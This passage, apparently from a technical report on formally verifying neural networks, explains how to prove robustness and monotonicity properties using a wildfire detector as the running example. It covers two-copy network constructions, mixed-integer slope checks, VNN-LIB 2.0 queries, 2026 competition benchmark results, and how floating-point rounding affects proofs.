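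*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses "structural robustness" to mean resistance to coordinated changes such as filtering. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) addresses changes to an image's frequency content, the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image. The conversion from waves back to pixels is linear, so a fixed layer can represent these changes exactly too.

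### Proven bounds for nonlinear changes

Rotating or shifting an image is nonlinear in the angle or distance, because each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* bounds each pixel's value above and below with piecewise linear functions and proves that the bounds hold over the whole range of angles or distances. Like a box around the scaled fires, the region within these bounds includes some images that no rotation or shift in the range can produce, but an UNSAT answer is still valid.

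The same idea could replace the wildfire surrogate. An engineer would divide the four-dimensional box into cells and approximate the blur function in each cell by a linear function of the parameters, plus an error term with a proven bound. Each query would then need only a linear layer in front of the detector. For a smooth blur function, halving the sides of the cells reduces the error bound to about a quarter but creates 16 times as many cells. The engineer would still need to know how fast the manufacturer's function can change.

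A cruder enclosure gives each pixel its own interval. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera movement in indoor scenes. Each interval runs from the lowest to the highest value the pixel takes in views rendered from a range of camera positions. The movement has a single parameter, but the resulting box has 5,376 dimensions. The benchmark covers only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

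### Generative models as input layers

There may be no formula for changes in weather, lighting or scenery. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can then serve as the input layer. The verifier varies a few latent variables, the generative model turns them into an image, and the network under test processes it.

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark on real-world distribution shifts in which a generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and a description of a distortion, and produces the distorted image for a classifier. The query requires the classifier to give the correct digit for every distortion in a small ball of the latent space. The benchmark lists 792 inputs, of which 784 correspond to a fixed image of 28 × 28 pixels, so presumably only eight vary.

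An UNSAT answer covers everything the generator produces from that ball, but not real distortions the generator never learned to make. A counterexample may also be an image that would never occur. The distortion in this benchmark is a shear, which has an exact formula, so researchers could measure how much of the true range the generator covers. This comparison is impossible for most changes of scenery.

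In another benchmark, cGAN, a generator draws the view from a car with an obstacle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier varies the given distance and four latent variables for the environment, and checks that the estimate stays close to the given distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree but not that either is right, since a generator that draws the obstacle too far away would pass if the estimator made the opposite error.

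Generators can be far larger than the wildfire surrogate. The cGAN networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, although only five inputs vary. They also have no exact reference function, so the repair with an error bound $\delta$ cannot be used for them. That repair is possible for the wildfire detector, at least in principle, because the manufacturer's function gives the correct patch for every point in the box.

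## Comparing any two inputs instead of one scene

To check anchored monotonicity for one scene, the verifier compares a run of the network on an unknown input with a known baseline score. For global consistency, neither score is known in advance, so the verifier must compare two runs on unknown inputs.

### A property of two runs

A single missed fire is enough to prove that a detector violates detection preservation, but proving that it violates monotonicity requires comparing its scores on two inputs. The toy network's score of 1.04 at intensity 1.6 is a violation only because a weaker fire, at intensity 1.2, scores 1.2.

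A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs of the same program. If two runs are always enough to show a violation, it is also called a 2-safety property. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) applies the idea to neural networks, with monotonicity and global robustness as examples.

Robustness is a sensible requirement around a single input, but global robustness, which must hold for all inputs, can be too strong. If any two nearby inputs must get the same class, the network has to give every input the same class, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other. Boetius and Leue therefore use weaker versions, such as one that limits how much the scores may change. Monotonicity doesn't need to be weakened in this way. If the score never falls over a small increase in the input, it never falls over a large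 one either, which is what the specifier wants.

### Building the two-copy network

A verifier that accepts one network and a box of inputs can still compare two runs if both take place inside one larger network. Let $x$ be the first input and $v \ge 0$ the increase, so that the second input is $x + v$. The construction has three parts:

1. A linear layer takes $x$ and $v$ and outputs $x$ and $x + v$.
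2. Each trained layer appears twice, side by side, with the same weights and no connections between the copies. If the original layer has the weight matrix $W$, the doubled layer has

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W \end{pmatrix}.$$

3. A final linear layer subtracts one score from the other.

The result is the two-copy network

$$D(x, v) = f(x + v) - f(x),$$

and the query asks for an $x$ in the input domain and a $v \ge 0$ with $D(x, v) < 0$. For a life estimator, whose output should fall as wear increases, the final layer subtracts the other way round.

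Inputs that must stay the same in both runs get no entry in $v$. In the toy network, the earlier frame must stay the same, so $v$ has one entry, for the current pixel. The verifier can return $x = (3, 4.2)$ and $v = 0.4$. The scores are 1.2 and 1.04, and $D = -0.16$.

At the edge of the domain, $x + v$ may be too large. If pixels range from 0 to 1, then $x = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$ give 1.4, which no image contains. One extra ReLU per input can cap the value at the upper limit $u$:

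$$\min(x + v,\, u) = u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - x - v).$$

The capped value is never below $x$, so the two inputs stay in order.

Boetius and Leue generalise this construction. One small helper network turns a box into the pairs of inputs that need comparing, and another checks whether the outputs satisfy the requirement. Engineers build both by hand from standard components, so they are exact, unlike the trained surrogate for blur. For monotonicity in input $i$, the first helper takes two arbitrary inputs and sorts their $i$-th entries, so the first copy gets the smaller entry.

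As printed, however, the paper's example lets all the other entries differ between the two inputs, which makes the requirement far too strong. If two inputs have the same $i$-th entry, each counts as at least as large as the other, so their outputs must be equal. A network could satisfy this only if its output depended on no entry except the $i$-th. The helper should give both copies the same values for the remaining entries.

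### What the second copy costs

The wildfire detector's convolutional and hidden dense layers have 39,552 outputs, so its two-copy network has 79,104. If every brightening of the current frame counted as an increase, the query would have 1,875 inputs (1,250 for $x$ and 625 for $v$), compared with one for the intensity query.

With $s$ unstable ReLUs per copy, doubling the network squares the worst-case number of on-off combinations, from $2^s$ to $2^{2s}$. For $s = 20$, that is an increase from about a million to about a trillion. Each copy also has more unstable ReLUs, because $x$ now ranges over the whole domain and few ReLUs stay on or off throughout it.

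A further loss comes from the relaxation, which treats the copies as independent. Take the monotone network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $v$ between 0 and 1. The first copy receives $x$ and outputs a value between 0 and 1, while the second receives $x + v$ and outputs a value between 0 and 2. From these ranges alone, the verifier can conclude only that the second output minus the first is at least −1. The difference would equal −1 if the first copy output 1 and the second output 0, but no $x$ and $v$ in these ranges produce that combination.

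Linear bounds are tighter because they keep some of the dependence on $x$. The first copy is at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second is at least $(x+v)/2$, so the difference is at least $(v-1)/2$, which is −0.5 in the worst case. No other permitted slope for the lower line improves this bound. The verifier therefore has to split a ReLU to prove monotonicity, even for a network with only one ReLU.

### Tracking the difference

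The proof becomes easy if the verifier also keeps bounds on the difference between matching neurons in the two copies. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the inputs to the same ReLU in the first and second copy, with $z' - z = \delta \ge 0$. Since a ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1,

$$0 \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z') - \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \delta.$$

For a negative $\delta$, the bounds are $\delta$ and 0. Linear layers are even simpler, because the added constants cancel and the differences are multiplied by the same weights as the values.

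| Bounds used for ReLU(x + v) − ReLU(x) | Proven minimum |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges for each copy | −1 |
| Separate linear bounds for each copy | −0.5 |
| Bounds on the difference | 0 (the true minimum) |

Difference bounds also become loose when weights are negative. An example is $h(d) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1)$ for $d$ between −1 and 2, again with $v$ up to 1. Its slope is 0, then 1, then 0.5, so it is monotone. But the bounds only place each ReLU's difference between 0 and $v$, so they allow the first to be 0 while the second is $v$, which would lower the score by $0.5v$.

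Splitting on the sign of $d$ is enough to decide the question. If $d \ge 0$, the first ReLU is on in both copies and its difference is exactly $v$, so the score rises by at least $0.5v$. If $d < 0$, then $d + v < 1$, so the second ReLU is off in both copies and only the first can change the score. A verifier therefore needs the ordinary bounds as well, to determine which ReLUs are on or off in both copies.

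The verifier PyRAT gets a similar benefit from zonotopes, sets that express every value as a constant plus multiples of a few shared variables. The inputs $x$ and $x + v$ share the variable for $x$, which cancels when the tool subtracts them. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for its relaxation error, which does not cancel between the copies. In a statement reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the PyRAT team says these sets allowed the tool to handle the new relations between inputs and networks in the 2026 competition.

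Boetius and Leue say that their general construction does not replace specialised techniques such as the Interleaving Twin Encoding, which other researchers have used to verify global robustness. They think it is useful because it lets general verifiers check properties that have no specialised tool, and allows a fair comparison where such a tool exists.

### Checking the slope everywhere

Monotonicity over small increases implies monotonicity over large ones, so a verifier can check the network's slope without needing a second copy of the network. On a box of inputs, a ReLU network is monotone in an input exactly when its slope in that direction is non-negative on every linear piece.

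Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, turn this into an optimisation problem. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

the slope with respect to input $\ell$ is the sum of $a_i w_{i,\ell}$ over the ReLUs that are on. Let $z_i$ be 1 if ReLU $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $l_i < 0 < u_i$ bound the value it receives. The task is then to minimise

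$$\sum_i a_i w_{i,\ell}\, z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad l_i(1 - z_i) \ \le\ w_i \cdot x + b_i \ \le\ u_i z_i.$$

The right-hand inequality forces $z_i = 1$ when the ReLU's input is positive, and the left-hand one forces $z_i = 0$ when it is negative. Everything is linear except that each $z_i$ must be a whole number, so this is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist. A minimum of zero or more proves monotonicity over the whole box.

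For the toy network with $d$ between −1 and 2, the slope is $z_1 - 1.4 z_2 + 1.4 z_3$. The second ReLU alone would give a slope of −1.4, but it can be on only when $d$ is at least 1.2, when the first is on too. So the true minimum is −0.4, for $d$ between 1.2 and 1.6. If the solver allows fractions for the $z_i$, it immediately gets −0.8, a safe but loose lower bound. Liu and colleagues point out that most solvers can stop early and return such a bound, which completes the proof if it is non-negative.

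A negative minimum needs checking before it counts as a violation, because the constraints allow $z_i$ to be either 0 or 1 where a ReLU receives exactly zero. For example, $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never decreases, but at $x = 0$ the program can switch on only the second ReLU and report a slope of −1, which neither neighbouring piece has. Evaluating the network at two points, one on either side of $x = 0$, shows that the violation is false.

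Checking a model by hand, one input at a time, can miss violations. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending in which 4 of the 13 inputs should have a monotone effect. For one person in the data, varying any one of those four inputs alone revealed no violation, but changing several together did. The slope test catches this because it covers every point of the box, including those reached after other inputs have already changed.

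The method scales poorly. Liu and colleagues call an exact solution impractical when there are too many integer variables, and give 1,000 as an example. For deeper networks, they verify blocks of two layers separately, which is enough because a composition of monotone functions is monotone. But a monotone network can fail this check, since two blocks that each reverse the order are monotone together but not individually. Liu and colleagues therefore train the network so that every block is monotone, so the block-by-block check suits networks trained this way and may fail on an ordinary detector.

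### Discrete inputs and the size of the violation

The output has no slope with respect to an input such as a switch position, so the verifier has to compare the outputs at neighbouring settings. A mixed-integer program can represent such inputs because it already contains whole-number variables. Engineers have used this approach on a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, where an estimate that changes in the wrong direction would matter for safety.

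Their analysis also estimates how much of the input space violates monotonicity, giving lower and upper bounds that tighten as the analysis continues. The toy network shows how such bounds can arise. Its slope is negative for $d$ between 1.2 and 1.6, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2. If we divide the range into eight cells of width 0.25, the cell from 1.25 to 1.5 violates monotonicity throughout, and the cells on either side violate it in part. Counting only the first cell gives a lower bound of 12.5%, and counting all three gives an upper bound of 37.5%. Smaller cells tighten the bounds.

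This percentage is more informative to an approval authority than a SAT result alone, because the result would be SAT whether a network fails on a tiny fraction of its inputs or on half of them. However, the percentage weights all inputs equally, and some may never occur in flight. A small violating region within normal operation could be worse than a large one among implausible inputs.

### When the target pattern varies too

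Proving consistency over many backgrounds creates no new kind of difficulty when the pattern $t$ is fixed, because the two inputs, $b + \alpha t$ and $b + (\alpha + c)\,t$ with $c \ge 0$, are linear in the unknowns $b$, $\alpha$ and $c$. An engineer with a short list of patterns can run one query per pattern.

Global consistency, as Amir and colleagues define it, also covers every admissible pattern $t$. When $t$ is unknown, the input contains the product $\alpha t$. No linear layer can compute this product, so the verifier has to relax it at every pixel of the pattern.

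Suppose $\alpha$ lies between 1 and 2 and a pixel of $t$ between 0 and 0.2. The tightest linear bounds are

$$\max(t,\ 2t + 0.2\alpha - 0.4) \ \le\ \alpha t \ \le\ \min(2t,\ t + 0.2\alpha - 0.2).$$

At $\alpha = 1.5$ and $t = 0.1$, the product is 0.15, but the bounds allow anything from 0.10 to 0.20. That is a large error for a detector of faint fires, and it can occur in every pixel at once. The largest error is proportional to the width of the range of $\alpha$. If the verifier cuts that range into ten slices, the error falls from 0.05 to 0.005 in all pixels, without splitting the pixels themselves.

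Another way to remove the product is to forget which pattern the scene already contains. Take some basic patterns $t^1, \dots, t^m$ and allow every increase of the form

$$v = c_1 t^1 + \dots + c_m t^m, \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

These increases form a cone, meaning that sums and positive multiples of them belong to the set too. The score must satisfy $f(x + v) \ge f(x)$ for every such $v$ and every $x$ in a domain that includes the planted scenes. This implies global consistency for all the patterns in the cone, since strengthening a fire from $\alpha t$ to $(\alpha + c)\,t$ adds $c\,t$, an allowed increase. Because $v$ is linear in the coefficients $c_i$, the two-copy network needs only a linear layer in front. The slope test is also simple, because it needs to check only the basic patterns. The slope along a mixture is a sum of positive multiples of their slopes, so if the score does not fall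 along any basic pattern, it does not fall along any mixture of them.

Comparing any two inputs makes the requirement stronger than intended. Take the contrast detector $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$ on a zero background, with two fire patterns that add $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ to the pixels $(p, q)$. The detector is consistent for both, since its score at intensity $\alpha$ is $0.5\alpha$ for the first and 0 for the second. But the cone also allows adding the second fire to the first, which changes the pixels from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$ and lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.

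Mixtures may not look like fires. Adding small fires at slightly different positions produces a broader, flatter warm spot, which could equally be a rock in the sun. A detector that recognises fires by their sharp contrast should lower its score as such a spot spreads, but the cone does not allow this.

In the extreme case the cone contains every brightening of the current frame. If the detector finds one fire, it must also raise an alarm for every crop that has the same earlier frame and is at least as bright in each pixel of the current one, including a uniformly hot patch of ground. A developer could satisfy this requirement only by accepting more false alarms or missing more faint fires. For the wildfire detector, separate queries for a list of patterns, or slices of $\alpha$ with a relaxed product, match the clients' requirement more closely.

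### How hard the problem is in theory

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares the difficulty of several verification problems. The monotonicity problem is to decide whether, within a set of inputs described by linear inequalities, a network's outputs never fall when a given input coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. For ReLU networks this problem is co-NP-complete, like the interval queries that verifiers use to certify robustness.

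A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so a method that solved it quickly for all networks could be used to solve all the others quickly too.

Wurm proves this second part with a small construction. From a logical formula he builds a ReLU network $\hat g(z)$ whose values lie between 0 and 1. It is zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and positive somewhere if one does. He then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 (here a single number, not a target pattern) and one more ReLU:

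$$M(z, t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat g(z) - t).$$

If $\hat g$ is zero everywhere, so is $M$, which is therefore monotone. If $\hat g(z)$ is positive for some $z$, then $M$ falls from that value to zero as $t$ rises, so $M$ is not monotone. Deciding whether $M$ is monotone in $t$ therefore decides whether the formula has a solution, which is known to be a hard problem.

As Wurm acknowledges, the ReLU result was already known from work on rules extracted from networks, which also allowed more general orders on the inputs. He adds an explicit construction that uses only ReLUs and extends to other activations. With the usual sigmoidal activations inside the network, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which researchers believe is harder than the ReLU case. This does not apply to a detector whose only sigmoid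 is at the end, because that sigmoid leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Wurm concludes that checking monotonicity "costs exactly what robustness certification costs, so the same solvers apply". The advice about solvers is sound, but the first half of the claim is easy to misread. The result concerns the worst case over all networks, with exact arithmetic, and doesn't capture differences that matter to an engineer. Two problems in the same complexity class can take $2^{20}$ and $2^{40}$ steps. Many ReLUs are also fixed in a robustness query around one image, while most can be either active or inactive in a global monotonicity query.

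The result also assumes that the unknown quantities enter the network linearly, which holds for $x$ and $v$ but not for the product $\alpha t$. It covers consistency for a fixed pattern and monotonicity over a cone, but global consistency with a continuously varying pattern may be harder.

### Writing the query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Roy and colleagues note that the merged files that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB requires also prevent solvers from sharing bounds across copies of the same network. A merged file contains one large network, and a solver would have to detect that half of it repeats the other half before it could track differences.

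Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025, allows several networks in one query and has a keyword, `equal-to`, for a second application of the same network. Leaving out the version line, a query for pairwise monotonicity of the toy network could read:

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input Weak real [2])
  (declare-output ScoreWeak real [1]))
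(declare-network second (equal-to first)
  (declare-input Strong real [2])
  (declare-output ScoreStrong real [1]))

; allowed pixel values
(assert (and (>= Weak[0] 0.0) (<= Weak[0] 5.0)))
(assert (and (>= Weak[1] 0.0) (<= Strong[1] 5.0)))
; same earlier frame, brighter current frame
(assert (== Strong[0] Weak[0]))
(assert (>= Strong[1] Weak[1]))
; forbidden: the stronger signal gets the lower score
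(assert (< ScoreStrong[0] ScoreWeak[0]))
```

The answer is SAT, for instance with the pixels (3, 4.2) and (3, 4.6). The file needs no helper layer, no $v$ and no cap at the edge of the domain. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares a network with the same structure as an earlier one, such as a retrained version.

### Monotonicity in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included a benchmark called monotonic_acasxu_2026, available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. It has 50 queries on 31 networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each found counterexamples for all 50 queries, and CORA found them for 47.

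Ladner and colleagues have not yet described the exact property. It is not very surprising that every instance was disproved, since ACAS Xu networks score five possible manoeuvres, and there is no obvious reason why such a score should rise or fall steadily with any input. With no instance proved, the results also don't show how well the method can prove that the property holds, which is the harder half of the task.

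A companion benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, is more informative about proofs, although it too lacks a description. Its name suggests that it compares networks with the same structure. It is also available only in version 2.0.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 32 |

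PyRAT proved more properties than Vibecheck here, although Vibecheck finished well ahead of it in the regular track. PyRAT's shared variables may be the reason, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that. The standard ACAS Xu networks are also tiny, with five inputs and 300 neurons, so we can infer little from the results about a detector with 1,250 inputs.

NN4Sys, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team and collaborators at Northeastern University, contains monotonicity properties for networks that run parts of computer systems. Some of these networks estimate how many records a database query will return, and others choose the quality of a video stream. Ladner and colleagues describe the property as comparing two inputs, where the larger input must get the larger output. NN4Sys also has a version 1.0 file for its queries, so these comparisons don't require the new language.

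No tool found a violation in any of the 194 queries. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163, NeuralSAT 121 and NNV 31. The queries cover both monotonicity and bounds on prediction error, and these totals do not separate the two. Because α,β-CROWN proved every query, every monotonicity property in the set has a proof, including any on the larger networks. But its developers helped design the benchmark, and they adjusted the networks and properties to suit the competition. The result shows that two-input proofs are practical for some real networks, but it does not show how the same tools would perform on networks that nobody had prepared for verification.

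### From all inputs back to chosen ones

Boetius and Leue object to local properties because such properties cover the input space only sparsely and give no guarantee for inputs far from known ones. This objection is serious for a network with a handful of inputs that can each take any value in their range, but weaker for images. Nearly every point in the box of all possible values for the 1,250 pixels looks like random noise, which the detector will not encounter in flight. Even an excellent detector may fail on such inputs, so a proof over the whole box may be impossible.

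Collins Aerospace therefore replaced its global properties with local ones at points from the test dataset. Local proofs can still support a statistical claim about new inputs if the points are a random sample of the conditions in service. When all $n$ independent points pass, the share of failing points in service is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, if all 2,011 wildfire scenes had passed and were such a sample, fewer than 0.15% of comparable scenes would fail, with the same confidence.

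Anchored monotonicity on two backgrounds does not guarantee it on the backgrounds between them. The toy network satisfies it on (3, 3) and (3, 3.6) but not on (3, 3.2).

An intermediate choice is to verify the convex hull of the recorded backgrounds, that is, all their weighted averages. With two backgrounds $b^1$ and $b^2$, a single extra input $w$ between 0 and 1 is enough:

$$L(w, s) = (1 - w)\,b^1 + w\,b^2 + s\,\tilde t.$$

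This layer is linear and its inputs form a box. A detection-preservation query has two inputs and one copy of the detector. An anchored monotonicity query also has two inputs but needs two copies, because the baseline score now depends on $w$. With more than two backgrounds, the weights must add up to 1, so the verifier must support that constraint as well as a box.

The hull is a poor fit for images. It contains averages of unrelated scenes, which look like double exposures, and it almost certainly leaves out the next recording, because independent noise in 1,250 pixels puts a new image outside the hull of a few thousand old ones. The hull suits an estimator that reads only two or three condition indicators at a time, because the hull of a few thousand recordings then contains most new ones, and the average of two recorded states is often a plausible state of the machine.

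## How solvers cover a continuous range and where they fail

The wildfire intensity query covers every number between 1 and 2, but a computer can run the detector on only finitely many of them. A verifier covers the rest by calculating bounds that hold over a whole range of intensities. These bounds settle most queries with one unknown, but may not settle a query when the score is very close to the limit or when several quantities vary together.

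### What sampling misses

Suppose an engineer runs a detector at 101 intensities, from 1.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.01, and never sees a score below the baseline. The score can still fall between two samples. To see this, add three ReLUs to the toy network on the background (3, 3), where the difference between the frames equals the intensity $s$:

$$-200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.501) + 400\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.505) - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.509).$$

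Their sum is zero except when $s$ is between 1.501 and 1.509, where it lowers the score by up to 0.8. At $s = 1.505$ the score is 0.28, compared with a baseline of 1. None of the 101 samples falls in that interval.

A finer grid would find this notch but could miss a narrower one, and Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that it is unclear in practice how dense the sampling must be. A cleverer search can also miss violations. SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, spreads its samples evenly, searches near the most promising ones for extreme outputs, and returns UNSAT if no violation is possible within the extremes it found. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox's one UNSAT answer for the Collins Aerospace life estimator therefore doesn't prove that no violation exists.

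Samples can support a proof if we also know how steep the score can be. Suppose it changes by at most $K$ per unit of intensity, and two neighbouring samples at a distance $h$ have the scores $g_1$ and $g_2$. At a point between them, $r$ away from the left sample, the score is at least $g_1 - Kr$ and also at least $g_2 - K(h - r)$. It is therefore at least the average of the two bounds:

$$\frac{g_1 + g_2 - Kh}{2}.$$

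If both samples exceed the baseline by a margin $m$, the stretch between them is safe as long as $Kh/2 \le m$.

For the original toy network, adding up the sizes of the weights gives $K = 1 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 3.8$. For $s \ge 1.04$, the score is at least 1.04, so the margin is 0.04 and a spacing of 0.021 is small enough. Checking 47 evenly spaced points therefore proves the property on $[1.04, 2]$. Adding the notch raises $K$ above 800, so the spacing has to be about 0.0001, which is fine enough to hit the notch.

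With this value of $K$, no grid can finish the proof on the remaining stretch, from 1 to 1.04. The sample at 1 is the baseline, which has no margin, so the formula requires the next sample's score to be at least $Kh$ higher. The score would have to climb at the maximum rate of 3.8, but it climbs at a rate of 1.

### Bounding the toy network

A verifier bounds the score on a stretch directly. For the toy network on $[1, 2]$, it has to show that

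$$f(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2) + 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6) \ \ge\ 1.$$

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. On $[1, 2]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ lies between 1 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)$ between 0 and 0.8, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6)$ between 0 and 0.4. The worst combination is

$$1 - 1.4 \times 0.8 + 1.4 \times 0 = -0.12.$$

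This is far below the true minimum of 1, because the value 1 in the first term requires $s = 1$ while the value 0.8 in the second requires $s = 2$.

A linear relaxation keeps track of $s$. The first term is simply $s$, since its ReLU is on throughout. The term with $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)$ has a negative weight, so the verifier needs an upper line for it, and the line through the two ends of the range is $0.8(s-1)$. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6)$ it needs a lower line, $\lambda(s-1.6)$, with a slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Together these give

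$$f(s) \ \ge\ s - 1.12\,(s-1) + 1.4\,\lambda\,(s-1.6).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $s$, so its minimum is at one of the ends. It equals $1 - 0.84\lambda$ at $s = 1$ and $0.88 + 0.56\lambda$ at $s = 2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the bound is exact at $s = 1$ but too low at $s = 2$. Increasing $\lambda$ raises the bound at $s = 2$ but lowers it at $s = 1$. The minimum is largest at $\lambda \approx 0.086$, where both ends give 0.928, which is still too low for a proof.

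The verifier therefore splits the range at 1.5. On the left half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6)$ is always off and drops out. The upper line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)$ now ends at the point (1.5, 0.3), which makes it $0.6(s-1)$. The bound becomes

$$s - 0.84\,(s-1) = 0.84 + 0.16\,s,$$

and its minimum, at $s = 1$, is 1.00.

On the right half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)$ is always on and equals $s - 1.2$. Only $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6)$ still needs a relaxation, so

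$$f(s) \ \ge\ 1.68 - 0.4\,s + 1.4\,\lambda\,(s-1.6).$$

With $\lambda = 2/7$ the terms in $s$ cancel and leave 1.04. Both halves now reach the target of 1, so the property holds on the whole range.

| Stretch | Interval arithmetic | Best linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.12 | 0.928 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The choice of $\lambda$ affects how many cuts are needed. On the right half, $\lambda = 0$ gives only 0.88 and $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.94, so a tool limited to these two slopes would have to cut again, at 1.75 and at 1.625. α,β-CROWN instead improves its bounds with gradient ascent. Interval arithmetic can also prove the property, but halving every stretch that fails produces 15 stretches instead of two.

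SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the 2026 competition, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and optimises linear bounds but does not use branch and bound. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The two tools also differ in other ways, so splitting does not explain the whole gap.

### The zero margin at the baseline

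For the toy network, the bound on the left half of the range was exactly 1.00, equal to the baseline. Every anchored query has zero margin at $s = 1$, so no bound on an interval that includes this point can exceed the baseline.

In the toy example, the upper line touches its ReLU at $s = 1$, so the bound is exact there. In a deeper network, the verifier usually overestimates a ReLU's input range, so the line it draws passes slightly above the true value and the bound at $s = 1$ falls a little below the baseline. Further splitting helps because normally no ReLU switches on a short enough stretch next to $s = 1$, so the network is linear there and the verifier can calculate its slope. If the score rises, the property holds on that stretch, and if it falls, there is a real counterexample arbitrarily close to the baseline.

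Rounding is a separate problem that splitting cannot solve. On the background (3, 3.01), the difference between the frames starts at 1.01, and the toy network's score never falls below its starting value, also 1.01, so the property holds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers carry only about seven significant digits, so 3.01 + 1 comes out as 4.0100002, and subtracting 3 leaves 1.0100002. If an engineer measures the baseline this way and writes 1.0100002 into the query, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic finds a lower score of 1.01 at $s = 1$ and answers SAT. This answer is correct for the query as written, even though no fire's score has dropped.

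Two programs with the same weights can give different results, because rounding depends on the number format and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the subtraction comes before the addition, 32-bit arithmetic also gives 1.

Rounding can break the monotonicity of a function that is monotone over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows this for SoftSign, the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at $x = 15$ but about 0.93749994 at $x \approx 15.000003$. For the larger input, the denominator falls midway between two representable numbers and rounds up, which makes the quotient too small. A deployed program can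 therefore violate strict pairwise monotonicity even though a proof over the real numbers is correct.

Ideally, verification would cover the deployed program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the examples and an incorrect one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so they probably could not verify the wildfire detector.

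A neural network verifier can stay sound despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim this soundness for the tool when it runs on a CPU. But a lower bound rounded down will nearly always fall just below the baseline at $s = 1$, so a verifier that rounds this way is less able to prove a query with zero margin than one that doesn't.

### Ways to restore a margin

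The usual remedy is to add a tolerance $\eta$, so that the query forbids only scores below $y_{\text{base}} - \eta$. A tiny $\eta$ is enough to cover rounding. The later convolutional layers of the wildfire detector sum 576 products for each output, and the worst-case error of such a sum in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.003% of the sum of the products' absolute values. Errors accumulate across layers, but typical errors are much smaller than the worst case.

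A larger tolerance also reduces the solver's work. With $\eta = 0.08$, the target for the toy network falls to 0.92. The linear relaxation gives a bound of 0.928, so it proves the property on the whole range without a split. However, the solver then doesn't report real drops of up to 0.08.

Alternatively, the engineer can start the range slightly above the baseline, say at $s = 1.01$, and keep the original baseline score. If the score rises at a rate of 1, this creates a margin of 0.01. The guarantee remains strict but no longer covers intensities between 1 and 1.01. By the same argument as for the grid, a dip in this gap can be at most $K \times 0.01/2$ deep, which is 0.019 for the toy network. If the score is flat near the baseline, a later start does not help because the margin at 1.01 is still zero, whereas a tolerance works in both cases.

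The engineer can also close the gap between 1 and 1.01 by checking the slope there. In the toy network on the background (3, 3), no ReLU switches in this interval and the slope is 1, so the score cannot fall. Together with a proof from 1.01 to 2, this covers the whole range without weakening the property, but every scene needs a second kind of check.

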